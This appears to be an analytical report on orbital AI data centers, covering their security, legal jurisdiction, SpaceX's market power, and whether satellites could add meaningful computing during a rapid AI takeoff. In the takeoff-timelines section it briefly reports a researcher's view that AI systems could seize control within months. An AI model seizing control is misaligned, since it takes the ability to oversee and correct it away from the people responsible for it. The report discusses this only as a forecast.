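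An enemy could easily find the computers, because anyone with a radar or a good telescope can track a 70-meter satellite. Several countries have shown they can hit a satellite with a missile. In 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own at an altitude of about 480 kilometers, producing more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. SpaceX would lose only 120 kilowatts of computing capacity with each AI1 destroyed, so an attacker would need thousands of missiles to destroy a gigawatt directly. The debris from a few hits could do much more damage than the hits themselves, though it would also threaten the attacker's satellites.

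Attacking equipment on the ground is cheaper than attacking satellites. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network without attacking the satellite itself. A fleet of AI satellites would also rely on control centers, software updates and the Starlink network, and a fault in any of them could cut off many satellites at once.

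Governments are interested in orbital computing for military use. NSDPI (2026), a national security institute at the University of Virginia, argues that the United States should ask whether orbital computing would be secure and resilient, as well as whether it would be cheaper. It reports that China is making its Three-Body constellation part of a wider military and intelligence strategy. If armed forces come to depend on orbital data centers, the satellites will become more attractive targets, including those that mainly run chatbots.

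### Which country's law applies

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. Governments must also authorize and supervise the space activities of their own companies. A separate convention makes the launching country liable for damage, a term that includes both the country that arranged the launch and the one whose territory the rocket left from. A Starmind satellite that SpaceX builds, launches and registers in the United States is therefore subject to US law wherever it flies.

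Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit legal ambiguity about computing in space. SpaceX would find that difficult, because the company, its staff and its launch sites are within reach of US courts. European rules on AI and personal data can also apply to services that people in Europe use, wherever the computers are. The risk is greater with a company that registers its satellites in a country with weak rules, as shipowners do with their ships. Even such a company would probably have to buy a launch from the United States, which could refuse.

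The more immediate gap is within the US government, where the FCC licenses satellites' communications and the FAA licenses launches, but neither examines which AI models the satellites run. Inspectors also can't visit a satellite to see what its chips are doing, but they could estimate its maximum computing power from the ground, because the visible area of its solar panels limits how much electricity it can use.

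### One company with the rocket, the satellites and an AI lab

SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, also owns the only rocket likely to launch orbital data centers cheaply in the next several years. It also runs the Starlink network that would carry their data. Forethought raises the concern that this could concentrate power in one company.

SpaceX could charge competitors such as Starcloud more for launches and data links, or launch its own satellites first when Starships are scarce. If that happened, Google could keep building data centers on the ground, an option that a startup working only in orbit would lack.

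The licence could strengthen SpaceX's position, though it gives the company no exclusive right to any orbit. The first satellites into the dawn-dusk band will make it harder for later operators to find safe paths through it. With permission for a million satellites and no serious deadline before 2035, SpaceX would have plenty of time to occupy the best altitudes. Viasat made a similar complaint to the FCC about a separate Starlink plan, saying SpaceX could "foreclose other operators" from limited orbits and frequencies.

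The US government has considerable power over SpaceX because the company needs federal licences for its launches and satellites. Other governments have much less. They can refuse to let SpaceX sell its services in their countries, but they have no practical way to inspect or switch off computers that pass overhead several times a day.

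## Whether orbit could relieve the power shortage during an AI takeoff

If AI progress speeds up sharply, how soon a gigawatt of capacity starts running could matter more than its price. Orbital data centers could affect a takeoff only if many of them were running before or during it. Forecasters disagree widely about when a takeoff might begin, and some changed their dates more than once in 2026.

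### When forecasters expect a takeoff

One of the earliest predicted dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Such an AI would be so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

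Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR thinks that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

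The new dates don't depend only on that model, because several simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the group's forecasts can change by more than a year in a few months, so the new dates could move later again. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

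*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's estimate. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could seize control within 6 to 12 months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace at which it changes society. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. If they are right, better AI won't automatically speed up permits, factory construction or rocket launches.

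### Orbital and ground gigawatts in three cases

Morgan Stanley expects the computing capacity of the world's data centers to grow from 136 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 316 gigawatts in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). That is growth of about 23% a year.

The table compares this forecast with plausible orbital additions. A Starship carrying 100 tons of AI1 satellites at their target weight would add about 5.6 megawatts. The higher orbital figures through 2030 assume that Starship launches triple every year from five in 2026, and that every flight from 2028 carries AI satellites. The ground figure for 2035 continues the 2030 rate.

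| Period | Added in orbit | Added on the ground | Orbit's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Probably under 0.1 GW, at most 0.25 | 71 GW | Under 0.4% |
| 2029–2030 | Probably about 0.7 GW, at most 3 | 109 GW | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| 2035 alone | 3 to 14 GW | 60 GW | 5% to 19% |

A takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would have to run almost entirely on the ground. SpaceX doesn't plan to launch its first AI1s until the end of 2027. In October, Musk told investors that the company could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). That is 40 times the maximum that would be added in orbit by the end of 2028.

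An early takeoff might also depend more on better software than on new power. One of the models that Lifland and colleagues consult assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving the algorithms that run on existing hardware. In that case, an extra 0.1 gigawatts would matter even less.

Around 2030, orbital computing capacity would still be small compared with the capacity held up by ordinary construction delays on the ground. Morgan Stanley expects about five gigawatts of US data center capacity to slip into 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). Finishing those projects on time would add more computing in 2028 than all the satellites in the table would provide by the end of 2030.

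Orbit's share would be larger under the IEA's forecast, which has data centers' average power use growing by only about 11 gigawatts a year. That figure is lower than Morgan Stanley's partly because it measures electricity used rather than equipment capacity, but the IEA is probably also more cautious about growth. Half a gigawatt of satellites, the most likely addition in 2030, would be about 4% of the total added that year. If launches tripled every year, orbit would add about 2.3 gigawatts in 2030, or 17%.

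*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a projection by Epoch AI and EPRI that the world will have 100 gigawatts of AI computing in 2030 if it keeps growing at the 2025 rate. Orbital data centers would probably supply less than 1 gigawatt of that.

Orbital data centers could help substantially if a takeoff begins in the mid-2030s. If Starship launches doubled every year, SpaceX would make 2,560 flights in 2035, about seven a day, which could carry 14 gigawatts of AI1s. If regulators allowed only the 576 launches a year that they have approved or SpaceX has requested, those flights could carry 3 gigawatts.

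Forethought considers it credible that orbit could house "much or even the majority" of new computing during the 2030s, even without transformative AI. To match 60 gigawatts of new capacity a year on the ground, SpaceX would need about 30 Starship flights and 1,400 new satellites a day. Orbit could therefore house the majority of new computing only in the late 2030s, if at all, and the atmospheric effects of so many satellites burning up could prevent it.

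According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed, so outsiders will be able to follow the buildup. If the reports still show only a few thousand satellites in 2032, orbital data centers won't be ready for a takeoff in the mid-2030s.

### Whether finished chips are waiting for power

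Satellites add power but not chips, so orbit's contribution is

extra computing = the smaller of (orbital capacity) and (chips that have no power on the ground).

EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports the bank's projection that US developers could be short 32 gigawatts of power by 2028, about 34% of what they need, and about 72 gigawatts by 2029. Bryant's *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) reports that the bank's analysts see "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them".

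These estimates already include power plants at data centers. Morgan Stanley expects about 19 gigawatts of on-site gas and 6 gigawatts of fuel cells from 2026 to 2028, according to 李 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*. The chief executives of Nvidia and Broadcom, which design many of the world's AI chips, consider power harder to arrange than chips or memory. For example, a 1.3-gigawatt Oracle project in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028 or even spring 2029 because regulators have restarted their review of its transmission line. The whole orbital fleet will probably have less capacity in 2030 than this one site.

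AI companies have nearly $350 billion of assets that are not yet in service, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. That figure can include buildings and equipment under construction, so it doesn't show how many finished chips are idle. Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help one developer build data centers, which suggests that it doesn't expect enough sites to be built without its help.

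There is still little direct evidence of large stocks of idle chips. EconoTimes forecasts that cloud companies "could" have to store GPUs. Bryant notes that Amazon avoids the problem by buying servers only a few months before a building opens. Half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 have not broken ground, but their owners may not have bought the chips yet. Companies can also send chips abroad, and Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the US share of world computing from 60% to 55%.

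A power shortage could reduce AI computing even if no chips pile up, because customers who can't power new chips will order fewer. A reliable supply of satellites could sustain those orders, and factories would then make chips they otherwise wouldn't. This is a better argument for orbit than the argument that GPUs would sit idle, but it works only if chip makers trust the satellites to arrive on time.

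The IEA expects the memory shortage to last through at least 2027, and GPUs can't be finished without memory, so memory and power could both limit computing that year. If Morgan Stanley is right, power would become the tighter limit in 2028 and 2029, and nearly every chip in orbit would then add to total computing. But the US power gap would be 32 gigawatts, and there would be at most a quarter of a gigawatt of satellites, so the shortage of satellites would limit orbit's contribution.

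In the 2030s, chips could become the limit instead. Musk wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, but Van Berkel points to a forecast in which the world's yearly investment in 2030 is well below 100 gigawatts for AI training and for AI inference. Forethought also thinks chip production, rather than launches, may be the limit by the time Starship can fly often enough.

### What an earlier gigawatt is worth

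A company loses money when chips it has already bought sit idle for lack of power. Forethought prices a gigawatt of IT hardware at $25.6 billion, so over a five-year life each idle year wastes about $5 billion. In the study's most expensive orbital case, with launches at $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt in orbit costs $10.6 billion more than a gigawatt on the grid. Waiting about two years for a grid connection would cost almost as much.

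Other ground sites change the comparison:

| Ground alternative | Extra cost of orbit at $250 per kilogram | Head start orbit needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | $10.6 billion | 2.1 years |
| Own solar and batteries with gas backup | $11.4 billion | 2.2 years |
| Own solar and batteries only | $5.7 billion | 1.1 years |

Rather than store their chips for two years, most companies would install their own power, which they can do quickly. xAI had its first Memphis data center running in 122 days, according to Forethought. Orbit can't start 2.2 years sooner than a solar-and-gas site that takes two years to build. Orbit could be worth the cost only where turbines were sold out and local opposition also delayed solar farms.

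The $5 billion figure could also be too low. Chips are worth most when they are new, so losing their first year of use costs more than losing their fifth. In a takeoff, newer chips might come out faster, which would make waiting more expensive. But that would hurt satellites too, since nobody can replace their chips.

Revenue gives another estimate of the value of starting earlier. SpaceX's AI business brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Its computing capacity was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to EconoTimes, so it earned about $18 billion per gigawatt at an annual rate. Forethought estimates that a ground site costs about $7.5 billion per gigawatt per year, which leaves around $10 billion. At that rate, starting one year earlier would cover nearly all of orbit's extra cost.

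That comparison overstates the case for orbit because SpaceX's AI revenue includes software such as the chatbot Grok and the coding tool Cursor. Bryant also describes the rates SpaceX charges for computing as "astronomical", and those rates could fall as more data centers open. They could instead rise during a takeoff, since a leading AI company might pay almost any price to stay ahead.

Paying more still can't get the satellites into orbit sooner. Starship's latest flight cost about $1,900 per kilogram, and at that price SpaceX would pay $34 billion just to launch a gigawatt of AI1s at their target weight. Even a company willing to spend that much in 2028 couldn't buy the 180 flights needed. On the ground, the same money would pay for many turbines and batteries, and for overtime work.

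### If AI and robots built the rockets

A takeoff could speed up the space industry, which is the best argument for expecting more from orbit than past growth suggests. SpaceX builds identical satellites in one factory and already has a licence for a million of them. Robots could expand that factory day and night, while each new data center on the ground would still need its own land, permits and grid connection.

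A simple formula shows why this could matter:

speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Here f is the share of a project's time that AI can't shorten, and s is how much faster AI makes the rest. Suppose AI makes design and construction ten times faster. A data center that spends five of its seven years in a grid queue would still take 5.2 years. If a batch of satellites normally takes a year and only a tenth of that time is fixed, it would be ready in about 10 weeks, more than five times faster.

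Orbit's advantage nearly disappears against a ground site with its own power. Suppose the site takes two years to build, including three months for permits that AI can't shorten. With the same tenfold speedup on the rest of the work, it would be ready in about five months, or 4.7 times as fast. Orbit has a lasting advantage only if permits and grid queues delay nearly every site on the ground.

Land is unlikely to limit solar power for AI in the United States. A gigawatt of continuous power takes about four gigawatts of solar panels, which would cover roughly 100 square kilometers. Supplying 100 gigawatts continuously would take about 1.4% of the area of Texas. Local opposition could still stop many projects, but developers have many sites to choose from.

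Robots would also relieve the shortage of skilled labor, one of the main shortages on the ground. 李 reports an estimate by the think tank CSIS that the United States needs more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030, and that the existing workforce can support only 10 to 20 gigawatts of new gas power a year. Robots that could assemble satellites could probably also help make transformers and install solar panels. AI could also do much of the engineering behind grid studies, though utilities and regulators would still have to accept the results.

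To see how much the ground's response matters, suppose that Starship reaches 45 flights in 2028 and that AI then doubles the pace of the whole launch industry. Flights would increase ninefold each year instead of tripling. SpaceX would make 405 flights in 2029 and about 3,600 in 2030, enough to launch 20 gigawatts that year.

If ground construction stayed on Morgan Stanley's forecast, orbit would supply a quarter of the capacity added in 2030. If AI doubled the pace on the ground too, ground data centers would add about 165 gigawatts in 2030, and orbit's share would fall to 11%. Chip factories would also have to keep up with construction both on the ground and in orbit, which may be the least realistic part of the example.

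Reaching even 11% would take ten Starship flights and more than 460 new satellites every day. AI can improve designs and find faults in simulations, but most of Starship's problems so far have become clear in flight. SpaceX hasn't yet flown the same upper stage twice. To test each change to the heat shield, it has to launch a ship, bring it down and inspect it. New factories also need machines and materials from suppliers who may not have sped up as much.

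Some of the fixed time comes from rules, which governments can change. Kapoor and colleagues argue that after finding such a bottleneck, analysts should ask whether institutions can remove it safely. If the US government decided that AI computing was urgent, it could raise the limits on Starship launches. Forethought notes that the government could also speed up permits on the ground or create special zones where data centers don't need them. Faster permits would help sooner than higher launch limits, because the equipment for ground power already works and crews know how to install it.

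Orbital data centers would therefore gain most from an uneven takeoff, in which robots spread quickly through factories and the government allows almost unlimited rocket launches, but local permits remain slow. Such a takeoff is possible, but planners who depend on it should state that assumption.

### How much of the work orbit could take over

Because training across satellites is limited, orbital data centers would mainly run inference, small experiments and sampling for reinforcement learning. Together these could make up more than half of a leading AI company's computing. A takeoff would probably raise that share, because running thousands of copies of an AI researcher is also inference. The AI researchers would still need large training runs on the ground to test their best ideas.

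Half a gigawatt of satellites could run about 11 million copies of an AI researcher, or about 2,600 per AI1. This assumes that the model needs ten times as many calculations per token as one with 70 billion parameters, and that each copy produces 100 tokens a second. But 100 gigawatts of AI computing on the ground could run 200 times as many copies if it did the same work.

Before 2031, the number of satellites will therefore limit orbit's share of AI computing far more than the kind of work will. Up to half of AI computing might suit orbit, but satellites would probably supply less than 1% of it, or about 3% if launches tripled every year. A large fleet in the mid-2030s could take over much more inference and free the biggest ground sites for training.

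Orbital data centers also have to compete for this work with data centers that already have power. Anthony (2026) reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled racks for inference in existing telecom buildings and rented data centers, because new AI sites take too long to build. Bryant describes a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that operators replace old chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's latest, which do far more computing with the same electricity. Both options are available now and suit the kind of work the first satellites would do.
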